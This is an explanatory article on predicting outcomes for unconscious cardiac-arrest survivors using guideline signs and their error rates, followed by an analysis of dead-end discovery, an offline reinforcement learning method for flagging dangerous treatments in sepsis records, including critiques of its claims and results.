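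A low score on its own is weak evidence that a patient will not recover. *Prediction of good functional outcome decreases diagnostic uncertainty in unconscious survivors* (Lagebrant, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) pooled four earlier studies with 3,388 patients to test possible changes to the procedure. Of the patients who didn't move at all on the fourth day, 17% had a good outcome six months later, compared with 76% of those who reached towards a painful stimulus.

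Doctors next rule out anything besides brain injury that could make the patient unresponsive. Sedatives and paralysing drugs are the most obvious causes, but a low body temperature, very low blood pressure, low blood sugar, sepsis and disturbed metabolism or breathing can also interfere. For sedatives, Nolan and colleagues use a rule from the diagnosis of brain death, which is to wait five half-lives of the drug that clears most slowly, leaving about 3% of it in the body. Propofol, a short-acting sedative, has a half-life of 2.3 to 4.7 hours, so doctors usually have to stop it at least 24 hours before the examination. Patients with failing kidneys or livers need longer, and cardiac arrest often damages both organs.

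Doctors also wait at least 72 hours after circulation returns before drawing any conclusion from the signs, although they can record most of them earlier. Most patients who will do well wake up during the wait and never need a prediction. Several of the signs also become more reliable with time.

### The six signs

The first sign is that the pupils don't react to light and the eyes don't blink when something touches the cornea. The brain stem controls both reflexes and withstands a lack of oxygen better than the rest of the brain, so if both are gone, the damage is probably extensive. For the same reason, many patients with a severely damaged cortex still have these reflexes. Sedated patients can have pupils so small that a doctor with a torch misses a slight reaction, so Nolan and colleagues recommend using an automatic pupillometer where one is available.

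The *N20* is an electrical wave that appears over the brain's sensory cortex about 20 milliseconds after a small shock to a nerve at the wrist. Doctors use electrodes to track the signal past the shoulder, up the neck and through the brain stem. If the signal passes through the brain stem but no N20 appears on either side of the brain, the cortex isn't responding.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Two patterns are bad signs. In *suppression*, the recording is almost flat, staying below 10 microvolts more than 99% of the time. In *burst suppression*, flat stretches make up 50–99% of the recording, with bursts of activity between them.

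Neuron-specific enolase (NSE) is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from injured nerve cells. Red blood cells contain it too, so damage to them can also raise the level. Laboratories check for this by measuring free haemoglobin, but free haemoglobin has a half-life of only two to four hours, compared with 30 hours for NSE, so NSE from red blood cells can remain in the blood after the free haemoglobin has cleared.

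*Status myoclonus* means continuous jerking of the whole body for at least 30 minutes. Briefer or scattered jerks don't count, because their false positive rate was as high as 22% in some studies. The last sign is widespread injury on a brain scan. On CT, swelling blurs the boundary between grey and white matter, while MRI shows restricted water movement, as it does after a stroke.

The ranges below come from Nolan and colleagues and Benghanem and colleagues.

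| Sign | When it counts | False positive rate | Sensitivity | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | From 72 hours | 0% | About 20% | Sedatives; paralysing drugs (corneal reflex) |
| No N20 on either side | From 24 hours | 0.2–0.3% | 38–45% | Misread recordings, barbiturates, low temperature or blood pressure |
| Suppression or burst suppression on EEG | After 24 hours | 0–5% | 6–48% from 48 hours | Heavy sedation |
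| NSE above 60 micrograms per litre | At 48 or 72 hours, or both | 0–5% at 48 hours | 42% in one study with a cut-off of 50 on day four | Damaged red blood cells, some tumours |
| Status myoclonus | Within 72 hours | 0–1% | Unclear, since sedation can hide it | Jerking that doctors classify wrongly |
| Widespread injury on a scan | CT up to day seven, MRI on days two to seven | 0–3% on CT | 14% on CT in the first day, 57% later | Differences between scanners and readers |

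The sensitivities are low because the tests are set to avoid false positives. NSE shows this trade-off clearly because doctors can put the cut-off anywhere. In one large trial, cut-offs of 48 micrograms per litre at 48 hours and 38 at 72 hours gave a false positive rate of 2%. The guideline's cut-off of 60 is stricter and misses more patients. A few people with very high levels still recovered, and in the 2020 review, it took cut-offs of 120 at 48 hours and 79 at 72 hours to avoid all false positives. Nolan and colleagues chose 60 instead, judging the remaining risk to be modest, especially since another sign has to confirm the result.

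They rejected some signs that identify far more of the patients who will not recover. An EEG that does not change when somebody speaks to the patient or causes pain had a sensitivity of 79% among 821 patients, higher than any sign in the table. Its specificity was only 60%, so it would have wrongly flagged two in five of the patients who recovered.

### From signs to a verdict

If an unconscious patient has at least two of the six signs after 72 hours, and nothing else explains them, doctors conclude that a poor outcome is very likely. In one comparison, this rule had a false positive rate of 0%, compared with 7% for the 2015 version, whose errors came from the pupil examination. The study was small, and the confidence interval for the newer rule reached 8%.

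Under the 2021 version, everyone else who entered the procedure was *indeterminate*: the evidence supported neither a good nor a poor prognosis. Since 2025, doctors have looked for signs of recovery in patients who don't meet the criteria for a poor outcome:

- a motor score of 4 or 5 at 72–96 hours;
- a normal NSE level, below 17 micrograms per litre, in the first 72 hours;
- a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges in the first 72 hours;
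- an MRI on days two to seven that shows no restricted water movement in the cortex or deep grey matter.

Signs of a good outcome don't have to be nearly as accurate as signs of a poor one, because a mistake leads to more treatment, not less. Among patients not predicted to have a poor outcome, more than 60% of those with at least one of these signs do well, as do more than 80% of those with two. The update specifies when to record the N20 and recommends a second CT scan at 72–96 hours if the patient is still unconscious and the first scan showed no injury.

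Lagebrant and colleagues applied the old and new rules to the same data. In the table, "recovered" means a good outcome at six months. Some of the recovery figures were calculated by subtraction from their totals.

| | 2021 rules | With the 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the procedure | 2,079 | 2,445 |
| Poor outcome likely | 874 (4 recovered) | 881 (4 recovered) |
| Recovery possible | No such verdict | 673 (411 recovered) |
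| Indeterminate | 1,205 (432 recovered) | 891 (279 recovered) |

The share of patients with an indeterminate prognosis fell from 58% to 36%, with no additional false positives. Almost all of the improvement came from the signs of recovery. Extending the procedure to patients with higher motor scores identified only seven more poor outcomes.

It matters that doctors check the bad signs first, because checking the good signs first would have put 63 patients in this data set in the wrong group. These patients had two or more bad signs and at least one good one, and all of them had a poor outcome. A good sign is more informative when there is only one bad sign. According to Nolan and colleagues, 104 patients in the same data set had one bad sign and at least one good one, and 33 of them (32%) recovered.

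Nearly a third of the patients who were still indeterminate also recovered. Nolan and colleagues recommend that doctors keep observing these patients and re-examine them for signs of waking. A patient can be indeterminate because the tests were inconclusive or because nobody did them. Among the 891 patients, 48% had no NSE measurement, 80% had no EEG and 97% had no MRI. Using these existing tests more often might settle many of these cases.

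The verdict protects patients only if doctors follow it. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, Smith, Douglass and colleagues (2026) studied an Australian hospital that introduced a fast NSE test. Before the test, doctors there withdrew treatment because of brain injury in 39 cases, and only 14 of those decisions were based on two signs. The paper also cites a matched-cohort study in which up to 18% of comparable patients with fewer than two signs recovered well when treatment continued.

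### How much zero errors can prove

Three validation studies of the 2021 procedure found no false positives. Only a patient who recovers can be a false positive, so this result is more reassuring if many of the patients studied recovered.

Let *p* be the true false positive rate and *n* the number of recovering patients. If the patients are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

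(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a procedure wrongly flags none of 100 recovering patients, the upper bound on its false positive rate is 3%. A procedure with a 3% rate would have about a one in twenty chance of wrongly flagging none of them.

A Korean registry study, *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, included 660 unconscious patients and tested every sign except status myoclonus. The procedure flagged none of the 108 who recovered, so the formula gives an upper bound of 2.8%. The published bound is 3.4% because its interval is two-sided and leaves 2.5% beyond each end, which changes the 3 in the formula to about 3.7. The other 552 patients determine the sensitivity, which was 58%, but don't affect the bound.

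In 2014, the two European societies counted a sign among the most robust if the upper bound on its false positive rate was below 5%. By the simple formula, that takes about 60 recoveries without an error. But in a survey of 640 doctors and other health workers, 51% thought that the false positive rate for withdrawing treatment should be no more than 0.1%. Showing that a sign meets that limit would take about 3,000 recoveries without an error. The pooled data from Lagebrant and colleagues contain 694 unconscious patients who recovered, and four of them were false positives.

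The false positive rate also depends on which patients are counted. Lagebrant and colleagues put the specificity of the 2021 rules at 99.6%, which means a false positive rate of 0.4%. But they included 1,126 recovering patients whose motor scores were too high for them to enter the procedure. Among the 436 patients who entered and recovered, 4 were false positives, or 0.9%. That rate is still low, but it is more relevant to a doctor whose patient has entered the procedure.

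Lagebrant and colleagues reviewed the four errors and found that three came from misclassified examination reports. Without those three, the error rate would be about 0.2%. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the signs themselves, but less so when judging hospital practice, where doctors also misread tests. In one large trial, the bad EEG patterns had a specificity of only 93% when each hospital's own staff assessed them.

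All of these calculations assume that researchers know which patients would have recovered, but they may not know this when doctors withdrew treatment. The Korean registry is useful partly because doctors there hardly ever did so.

### When two signs fail together

Suppose that each of two signs of non-recovery appears in 5% of patients who do recover. If these false positives are independent, both signs appear in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of recovering patients, or one in 400. Requiring both signs therefore makes false positives 20 times rarer than relying on either sign alone.

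However, the guideline accepts any two of six signs, which make 15 possible pairs. If a patient has all six tests and each has an independent 5% error rate, the chance of at least two false signs is about 3.3%. With a 1% error rate, it is about 0.15%. So each sign still has to be very accurate, even though the rule requires two.

A larger problem is that the errors may share a cause. Imagine 10,000 patients who would all recover, 500 of whom still have a sedative in their blood at 72 hours because their kidneys clear it slowly. Suppose the drug abolishes the eye reflexes in 60% of these 500 and, independently, suppresses the EEG in 60%. In the other 9,500, each sign wrongly appears 1% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

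| | Patients | Reflexes absent | EEG suppressed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still sedated | 500 | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| Free of the drug | 9,500 | 95 | 95 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 395 | 395 | 181 |

Each sign has a false positive rate of just under 4%. Both signs appear in 181 patients, nearly all of them sedated, whereas multiplying the two rates would predict about 16. Requiring both signs therefore roughly halves the errors, rather than making them 25 times rarer as the multiplication suggested.

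Usual doses of common sedatives hardly affect the N20. If doctors used it instead of the EEG, and it had a 1% error rate in all patients, only about four patients would have both signs. Excluding the sedated patients at the start would leave about one such patient, whichever pair of signs they used. In this example, checking for sedation helps more than adding a second sign.

Something similar probably happened in the fourth false positive in Lagebrant and colleagues' data. The patient had a suppressed EEG at 68 hours and no pupil or corneal reflexes on day four, so two signs indicated a poor outcome. By 172 hours, when doctors no longer suspected lingering sedation, the reflexes had returned, and the patient later had a good outcome. The treating doctors had never declared the prognosis poor. The error arose when researchers applied the two-sign rule to the records afterwards, so it is probably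 stronger evidence about using that rule automatically than about the full procedure.

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary sedation distorts the EEG. Benghanem and colleagues argue that light to moderate doses distort it little. In support, they note that patients with burst suppression had been getting less propofol than patients with a continuous EEG (2.07 against 2.67 milligrams per kilogram per hour). This suggests that propofol was not the main cause of the burst suppression. But patients with severe brain injury may need less sedation, and the infusion rate does not show how much of the drug has built up in patients whose liver or kidneys are failing. Benghanem and colleagues themselves urge caution when patients need deep sedation with two drugs.

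Benghanem and colleagues also propose a way to shrink the indeterminate group by counting milder EEG abnormalities, such as low voltage or a lack of reaction to stimuli. In a study of 1,076 patients, one abnormality predicted a poor outcome with a specificity of 81%, while two or more reached 98–100%. The result is promising, and the method would move about 31% of indeterminate patients into the poor-outcome group. But each patient's abnormalities all come from one recording, so a drug could produce several of them at once. They want other researchers to validate the method before doctors use it routinely.

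A single treatment can make different tests mislead for different reasons. Patients on an artificial heart and lung often need deep, prolonged sedation, which can affect their reflexes and EEG. The machine also damages red blood cells, which raises NSE. In one study of such patients, 6 of the 36 who recovered well had NSE levels above 100 after 48 hours. Reflexes and NSE are more or less independent evidence for most patients, but on this machine both can mislead at once. Nolan and colleagues say that nobody has validated a procedure for predicting the outcome of patients resuscitated this way.

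### The general design

The same design could be used for other predictions of irreversibility. It requires agreement between at least two sources of evidence that go wrong for different reasons, and a minimum wait to give temporary causes time to wear off. If the evidence falls short, there is a third verdict, under which doctors continue treatment and look again.

The strict standard for the other parts would be hard to defend without the third verdict, "indeterminate". In the pooled data, the 2025 rules flagged only about half of the unconscious patients who went on to have a poor outcome. If doctors had to sort everyone into "will recover" and "won't recover" at 72 hours, they would either give false hope to the families of the other half or loosen the criteria and let patients die who could have lived. Doctors can wait because a ventilator and drugs can keep most of these patients alive.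 Waiting requires days of intensive care, and some patients will survive with disabilities they would not have wanted. An indeterminate verdict gives much less protection where nobody can keep the situation stable, because the chance to act may pass before the evidence improves.

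## How dead-end discovery learns from intensive care records

Bedside tests infer irreversible damage from measurements of the patient. Dead-end discovery, the method Fatemi and colleagues published in 2021, instead uses records of thousands of earlier patients' conditions, treatments, and survival. From these records, a computer estimates how likely a patient is to die even with the best available treatment from then on. If the true probability is 100%, the patient is in a dead-end.

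### From safer exploration to treatments to avoid

The method began as a way to train agents that learn by trial and error. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied tasks in which an agent easily enters a dead-end and then keeps acting for some time before it fails. That time is mostly wasted, because nothing the agent does in a dead-end changes the outcome. The waste is greatest when dead-ends are common and rewards are far away, a combination they call the bridge effect.

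*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application for the same approach, illustrates the effect with a game. An agent has to cross a narrow bridge, and any step off it starts a fall of random length. If each random step has an even chance of staying on the bridge, an agent will take 15 safe steps in a row about once in 33,000 attempts. Standard training could need millions of attempts on bridges of up to 15 steps. With the new method, agents learned to cross a 25-step bridge in fewer than 3,000 attempts.

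The agent learns how dangerous each action is and chooses dangerous actions less often. At first, all actions are equally likely, which the application calls a "presumption of innocence". An action becomes less likely only as experience links it to dead-ends.

A program for intensive care can't try out treatments on patients to see which ones kill, the way an agent in a game can fall off the bridge thousands of times. It has to use offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from past records alone, and those contain only what doctors chose to do. Fatemi and colleagues therefore use the records to find treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. Finding the best one would require knowing how every alternative would have turned out, including treatments that doctors hardly ever gave to such patients. A treatment may be identifiable as dangerous just because similar patients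 got it and did badly.

### Two decision problems

Fatemi and colleagues model intensive care as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states and treatments in which the current state and the chosen treatment determine the probability of each next state. They make two copies of the process that differ only in their rewards:

- in the first, the step into death earns −1 and every other step earns 0;
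- in the second, the step into recovery earns +1 and every other step earns 0.

Neither copy discounts later rewards. Q_D(*s*, *a*) is the value, in the first copy, of giving treatment *a* in state *s* and then the best possible treatment at every later step. Q_R(*s*, *a*) is the corresponding value in the second copy.

In the first copy, a patient's rewards add up to −1 if she dies and 0 if she recovers, so the best policy minimizes the probability of death. Therefore, −Q_D(*s*, *a*) is the lowest achievable probability of death after giving treatment *a* in state *s*, and 1 + Q_D(*s*, *a*) is the highest achievable probability of recovery.

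After the treatment, the patient may die at once, enter a dead-end, recover at once, or reach some other state in which her fate is still open. Only immediate recovery carries no risk of death, so

−Q_D(*s*, *a*) = F_D + P_D + M_D,

where F_D is the probability of immediate death and P_D the probability of entering a dead-end. M_D is the probability that the patient reaches one of the other states and then dies despite the best care.

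In a hypothetical example, Treatment A immediately kills one patient in ten and puts two in ten into a dead-end. The other seven reach a state in which the best care saves 90%. Treatment B puts one patient in twenty into a dead-end, and the other nineteen reach the same state as Treatment A's seven.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate death (F_D) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dead-end (P_D) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
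| Later death despite the best care (M_D) | 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Lowest achievable probability of death (−Q_D) | 0.37 | 0.145 |
| Best achievable chance of recovery (1 + Q_D) | 0.63 | 0.855 |

A dead-end has a value of exactly −1, because every course from it ends in death. Conversely, if every treatment in a state has a value of −1, the state is a dead-end. No patient's total can be lower than −1, so the average can equal −1 only if every possible course ends in death. Each next state must therefore be either death or another state in which every treatment has a value of −1. The same applies to every later state, so recovery never becomes possible.

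Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some threshold separates the value of dead-ends from all other values. This result has limited practical use because no one could locate the threshold precisely enough from hospital records. A state with a 99.9% minimum chance of death has a value of −0.999, so the threshold would have to lie between −0.999 and −1.

The lowest achievable risk can be far below the estimate of an ordinary mortality model, which reflects the treatment that similar patients usually got. Suppose 60% of patients in some state died, but only 20% of those who got a vasopressor early. A mortality model would estimate the risk at 60%. The lowest achievable risk would be 20% or less if the patients who got the drug early were otherwise like the rest. That assumption is doubtful, because doctors choose treatments partly by how sick a patient looks.

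### Capping a dangerous treatment

Fatemi and colleagues want a policy to satisfy a condition they call treatment security. If a treatment has at least a probability λ of leading to immediate death or a dead-end, the policy should choose it with a probability of at most 1 − λ. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, the researchers' plain-language account, gives an example: if a treatment leads to one of these outcomes more than 80% of the time, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

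Nobody can apply this condition directly, because the records don't show who was in a dead-end. But −Q_D includes both F_D and P_D, so it is at least as large as their sum. A policy is therefore secure if, for every treatment, it obeys

π(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 + Q_D(*s*, *a*).

This caps treatment A at 63% of choices and treatment B at 85.5%, compared with 70% and 95% under the security condition alone. The caps are stricter because they also reflect deaths among patients who could still have been saved after the treatment.

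The rule would be strange advice for a doctor. B is clearly the better treatment, so if there are no others, the doctor should always give it, but both the cap and the security condition itself rule this out. A policy that gives A to 60% of patients and B to 40% counts as secure, even though at least 28% of its patients die, compared with 14.5% if everyone gets B.

Some states have no secure policy at all. If the only two treatments each offer at best a 40% chance of recovery, the caps on how often the policy may choose them add up to 80%, but its choice probabilities must add up to 100%. In a dead-end, every cap is zero. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that not every policy can be made secure.

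The rule makes more sense for exploration, where an agent has to try a range of actions to learn. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri divide each cap by the sum of all the caps, which would give A a probability of 42% and B 58%. If every action has a value of −1, the agent picks at random. With hospital records, Fatemi and colleagues use Q_D to flag risky treatments and leave the choice to the doctor, rather than applying the caps.

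### Is avoiding easier than choosing?

Microsoft says that dead-end discovery "provably requires exponentially less data than the standard methods". The proof supports something narrower.

If a program had the exact values of Q_D, it could also identify the best treatment, which is the one with the highest Q_D. Finding exactly what to avoid is therefore as hard as finding what to do. Avoiding is easier only because it tolerates more error. Fatemi and colleagues show that the caps still guarantee security if the estimates for dead-ends are correct and no other estimate is above zero or higher than the estimates for the states that follow it. The program therefore doesn't have to work out the best course of treatment from every state.

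The claim about exponential savings applies to a table with a separate entry for every state and treatment, all starting at −1. Any treatment that no patient received in a given state therefore counts as hopeless there, which Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge can increase false positives. The earlier method started every entry at zero, so an untried treatment did not count as hopeless.

A table is impractical for real patients, whose conditions hardly ever match exactly. Fatemi and colleagues instead use neural networks, which estimate values for unfamiliar combinations by generalising from familiar ones. If any of these values are too high, the proof no longer applies, and such networks are known to overestimate them. The theory gives good reason to expect that learning what to avoid is the easier problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network's caps are safe.

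### What the second network adds

Dead-end discovery trains one network to estimate Q_D and another to estimate Q_R. If every course ends in either death or recovery, the best chance of recovery is one minus the lowest chance of death:

Q_R(*s*, *a*) = 1 + Q_D(*s*, *a*).

For treatment A, both sides equal 0.63. The second value adds no information, and Fatemi and colleagues call it redundant when Q_D and the right threshold are known.

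It would add something if there were a third outcome, such as a draw in chess, which Microsoft mentions. A player who can force a draw but not a win has a Q_D of 0, because she can avoid losing, and a Q_R of 0, because she can't be sure of any chance of winning. In the sepsis data, however, every record counts as ending in recovery or death.

The method uses a second network because both values are only estimates. It raises a flag only if Q_D and Q_R are both below their thresholds, so either network can block a false alarm from the other. But the two networks are trained on the same patients and the same summaries of their condition, so they can easily make the same mistakes, much as two tests can both mislead in a sedated patient.

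A day before their records ended, Q_D flagged the current treatment of 1.1% of surviving sepsis patients at the stricter thresholds, Q_R flagged 1.2%, and both flagged 0.6%. If the flags had been independent, both would have appeared for about 0.01%. Requiring both flags only about halved the number of flagged survivors compared with using either flag alone. Some of these survivors may really have been in danger, so not every flag was necessarily an error.

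### From a chart to a flag

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Fatemi and colleagues divide each sepsis patient's stay into four-hour blocks, each described by 44 variables, such as age and lactate. They sort treatment into five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 combinations.

A single block doesn't show whether a patient is getting better or worse. The first network, for state construction, therefore combines the readings and treatments so far into a list of 64 numbers. It learns by predicting the next block's readings, on the theory that a summary good enough for that task contains what matters about the patient. The D-network and the R-network each take the 64 numbers and produce 25 estimates, one for each treatment.

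Training works backwards from the outcome. For a step that ends in death, the D-network's target is −1. For a step into recovery, it is 0. For any other step from state *s* to state *s′*, the target is the highest current estimate in the next state:

target for Q_D(*s*, *a*) = max over *a′* of Q_D(*s′*, *a′*).

If all 25 treatments look fatal in the last block before death, the treatment that led into that block starts to look fatal too. Over many rounds of training, the estimated danger spreads to earlier blocks, until it reaches one where some treatment could still save the patient.

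Fewer than one patient in ten died, so a random batch of steps contains few deaths. Fatemi and colleagues add two final steps from patients who died to every 62 steps drawn at random. This helps the network learn about a rare outcome, but it also makes death more common in training than it was in the hospital, which is one reason not to read the network's output as an exact probability.

The last part of the pipeline is the thresholds:

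| Flag | Q_D at or below | Q_R at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Red | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Fatemi and colleagues chose these numbers by comparing the estimates for patients who survived and patients who died. In both rows, the Q_R threshold equals the Q_D threshold plus one, as the equation above suggests.

The method flags a treatment using the estimates for that treatment, and flags a patient's state using the median of the estimates across all 25 treatments. The definition of a dead-end depends on the best treatment, but the method departs from it because the highest of 25 uncertain estimates is often high because of an error. As a result, a state can get a red flag even when as many as 12 treatments look safer than the threshold.

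A value of −0.25 is also far from −1. Taken literally, a red flag on a state means that after a middling treatment, at least one in four patients would die even with the best care from then on. That risk is serious, but a flagged patient may still have a 75% chance of recovery, so the flag doesn't show that death is unavoidable.

The action set also limits what the estimates can show. Its 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors don't include surgery, antibiotics or an artificial heart and lung. The model treats these as background care, given at whatever rate doctors used them. Even a perfectly estimated value of −1 would mean only that no combination of fluids and vasopressors could save the patient, given the other care such patients usually got.

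### LifeGate

Researchers can't check the method directly on hospital records because nobody knows which sepsis patients were truly in a dead-end. They can check it on LifeGate, the grid puzzle in which an agent tries to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates", because they wrote the puzzle's rules and can work out which positions are dead-ends.

The agent observes only its position. At each step, it can choose to move in one of four directions or stay where it is. On ordinary squares, it has a 40% chance of moving right regardless of its choice, and otherwise its choice takes effect. In the dead-end region, its choice has no effect, and at each step it has a 70% chance of moving right and a 30% chance of staying put, until it reaches a death gate.

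Discounting would make the edge of this region harder to identify, just as it would make a doomed patient look only moderately sick. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value would be about −0.96 beside the gate and −0.53 five moves away, though the agent is equally doomed on both squares.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) keeps the discount and adjusts the threshold instead. It assumes that an agent fails within at most *H* steps of entering a dead-end. Failure has a cost of 1, so with a discount factor γ, every dead-end has an expected cost of at least γ^(*H*−1), which is 0.39 when γ is 0.9 and *H* is 10. This threshold works where an agent in a safe state can avoid dead-ends with certainty, because safe states then have an expected cost of zero. In intensive care, the same threshold could also flag patients who have a 60% chance of living.

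Fatemi and colleagues trained on LifeGate using a plain table of values and stopped before the values had fully settled. Thresholds of −0.7 for Q_D and 0.7 for Q_R still separated most dead-end squares from the rest, although they missed some squares at the top of the region. A threshold of −0.2 gave earlier warning. The method works roughly as the theory predicts when an agent can try every move on every square, but hospital records are a much harder test.

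### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worried that the original method was too optimistic because it gives each treatment a single number, the expected *return* (the total reward that follows). Their method, DistDeD, estimates the whole distribution of possible returns and uses only the worst part.

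They measure that part with the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. To calculate it for an α of 0.35, they draw 1,000 samples from the estimated distribution, sort them, and average the lowest 350. The highest of those 350 is the value at risk, the cut-off for the worst 35%. If α is 1, the CVaR is the ordinary average, Q_D. A smaller α can't raise it, so the CVaR is never higher than Q_D.

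The exact distribution of returns would be simple for the two treatments described earlier. Out of 1,000 returns after treatment A, 370 would be −1 (deaths) and 630 would be 0 (recoveries). If α is 0.5, the CVaR is the average of the worst 500 returns, which are the 370 deaths and 130 of the recoveries, so it equals −370/500 = −0.74.

| | α = 1 (equal to Q_D) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
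| Treatment A | −0.37 | −0.74 | −1 | −1 |
| Treatment B | −0.145 | −0.29 | −0.725 | −1 |

Each patient's return is either −1 or 0, so if the lowest achievable probability of death is *p*, the CVaR is −*p*/α when *p* is below α and −1 otherwise. In other fields, CVaR adds information to an average because two investments with the same expected profit can have very different worst cases. Here, with only two possible returns, the probability of death already determines the whole distribution.

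With exact values, then, the CVaR adds no information to Q_D and only makes the threshold stricter. If α is 0.1 and the threshold is −0.5, the method flags any treatment with at least a 5% risk of death. A small α also hides differences in risk. At 0.1, treatments A and B both have a CVaR of −1, although A is more than twice as deadly. Killian and colleagues show that capping the probability of choosing each treatment at 1 + CVaR also keeps a policy secure, but here both caps would be zero, so a doctor following the policy could give neither treatment.

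In practice, the values are estimates, and the new version can still help if its estimates are better. On LifeGate, the original method's values were far too high in some places. Killian and colleagues trained both methods on a million random moves and then ran two deliberately bad policies 10,000 times. DistDeD raised the alarm three steps earlier on average, even though its threshold of −0.5 was nominally harder to reach than the original's −0.15.

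Both policies were designed to lead into the dead-end region, so the 10,000 runs couldn't show how often the method would raise false alarms on a safe route. A detector that sounded at the first step would have done even better on this test. The researchers did count alarms among sepsis survivors, and found that a smaller α caught more of the patients who died but also flagged more of those who lived.

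### Treatments nobody tried

The records might contain 200 patients in much the same condition who received 20 of the 25 treatments between them and all died. Whether their condition was a dead-end depends on the five treatments that none of them received. The network still guesses a value for each of those five by generalising from other patients. If the highest guess is −0.3, that becomes the state's best value, and it looks as if 70% of such patients could have been saved.

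Training makes this worse, because the target for each step uses the highest value in the next state. Random errors make some of the network's estimates too low and others too high, and taking the highest tends to select one that is too high. The error then spreads to earlier steps, as a real danger would. Fatemi and colleagues reduce this bias by using one copy of the network to pick the best treatment and another to estimate its value. This helps with random errors, but not when both copies are wrong about a treatment that rarely appears in the data.

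Killian and colleagues add a penalty from a technique called conservative Q-learning. Instead of minimising only the usual prediction error, training minimises

prediction error + β × penalty,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In its standard form, the penalty for one step in the records is

log Σ exp(Q(*s*, *a′*)) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where the sum covers every possible treatment *a′*, and *a* is the one the patient actually got. The first term pushes all values down, especially the highest. The second pushes the value of the actual treatment back up.

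Suppose there are three treatments. The patient got the first, which has an estimated value of −0.3. The two untried treatments have estimated values of −0.05 and −0.6. The penalty pushes these two estimates down with strengths of about 0.42 and 0.25, so the higher one is pushed down harder, and it pushes the first estimate up with a strength of about 0.67. Only the first treatment has an outcome to compare with its estimate, so the prediction error can counteract the push on that estimate but not on the other two.

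The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, β. Killian and colleagues chose 0.035 for the sepsis data, and their method did worse than the original when they raised β above 0.2. On the same patients, the penalty alone produced most of the improvement over the original method, as did the distributional network alone, and using both added only a little more. This is consistent with the gains coming mainly from better estimates rather than from the focus on worst cases.

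However, the penalty has its own bias, because it lowers the value of treatments doctors seldom gave, whether or not they do harm. This is reasonable for a strange combination of doses that doctors had good reason to avoid. But a treatment can also be rare because it is new, expensive or available in only a few hospitals, as the artificial heart and lung still is. If the model's action set included that machine, the penalty would lower its value for the kinds of patients who had rarely received it. Some of them could then appear beyond saving when the machine might have kept them alive.

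## What dead-end discovery found, and how much it shows

Hospital records don't show which patients were in a dead-end, so both studies of dead-end discovery check their flags against whether the patient died. This is a weaker test, because flagged patients who later died may have been in a dead-end, or they may have been very sick but a different treatment could have saved them.

### The 2021 results

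Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 adults with sepsis who spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. They counted deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, and 1,881 patients (9.6%) died in that window. The results come from the patients they held back for testing, of whom 282 died and 2,660 survived.

The table shows how often the method gave red flags to patients' states and to the treatments they were getting.

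| Hours before the record ends | State flagged, died | State flagged, survived | Treatment flagged, died | Treatment flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Red flags became much more common as death approached and stayed rare among survivors, so the networks clearly learned something about which patients would die. But even four hours before death, more than half of the patients who died had neither a red nor a yellow flag.

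Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The 24-hour row doesn't establish this. The method red-flags a treatment if the estimated risk of death after it is high, whether or not the treatment raised that risk. If a patient is so sick that every option is dangerous, the method flags all 25 treatments, including the best one. At 24 hours, it flagged the treatments of 12.2% of the dying patients and the states of 10.6%, so most of the treatment flags may simply reflect how sick the patients were.

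### How many flagged patients died

A doctor who sees a red flag needs to know how often patients with that flag die. Fatemi and colleagues report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered "unavoidable dead-end trajectories" by 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Applied to the whole test set, those percentages give about 7.6 flagged deaths and 5.3 flagged survivors, which means that about 59% of flagged patients died (the positive predictive value).

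But each row covers only patients whose records go back that far, so 282 and 2,660 are the wrong denominators. The paper doesn't give the right ones, but for the patients who died, you can work them out from the percentages. Alongside the 2.7%, the full results for 48 hours include 5.4% and 8.1%, for flags from one network alone. These percentages correspond to 5, 10 and 15 patients out of 185, so the claim about 48 hours is based on five patients.

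The same method doesn't work for the survivors, because their percentages are too small and too heavily rounded. The next table therefore includes all 2,660 survivors, as if all their records were long enough, so it probably overstates the number of false alarms.

| Hours before the record ends | Deaths flagged red | Survivors flagged red | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5 of 185 | About 5 | About 50% |
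| 24 | 26 of 246 | About 3 | About 90% |
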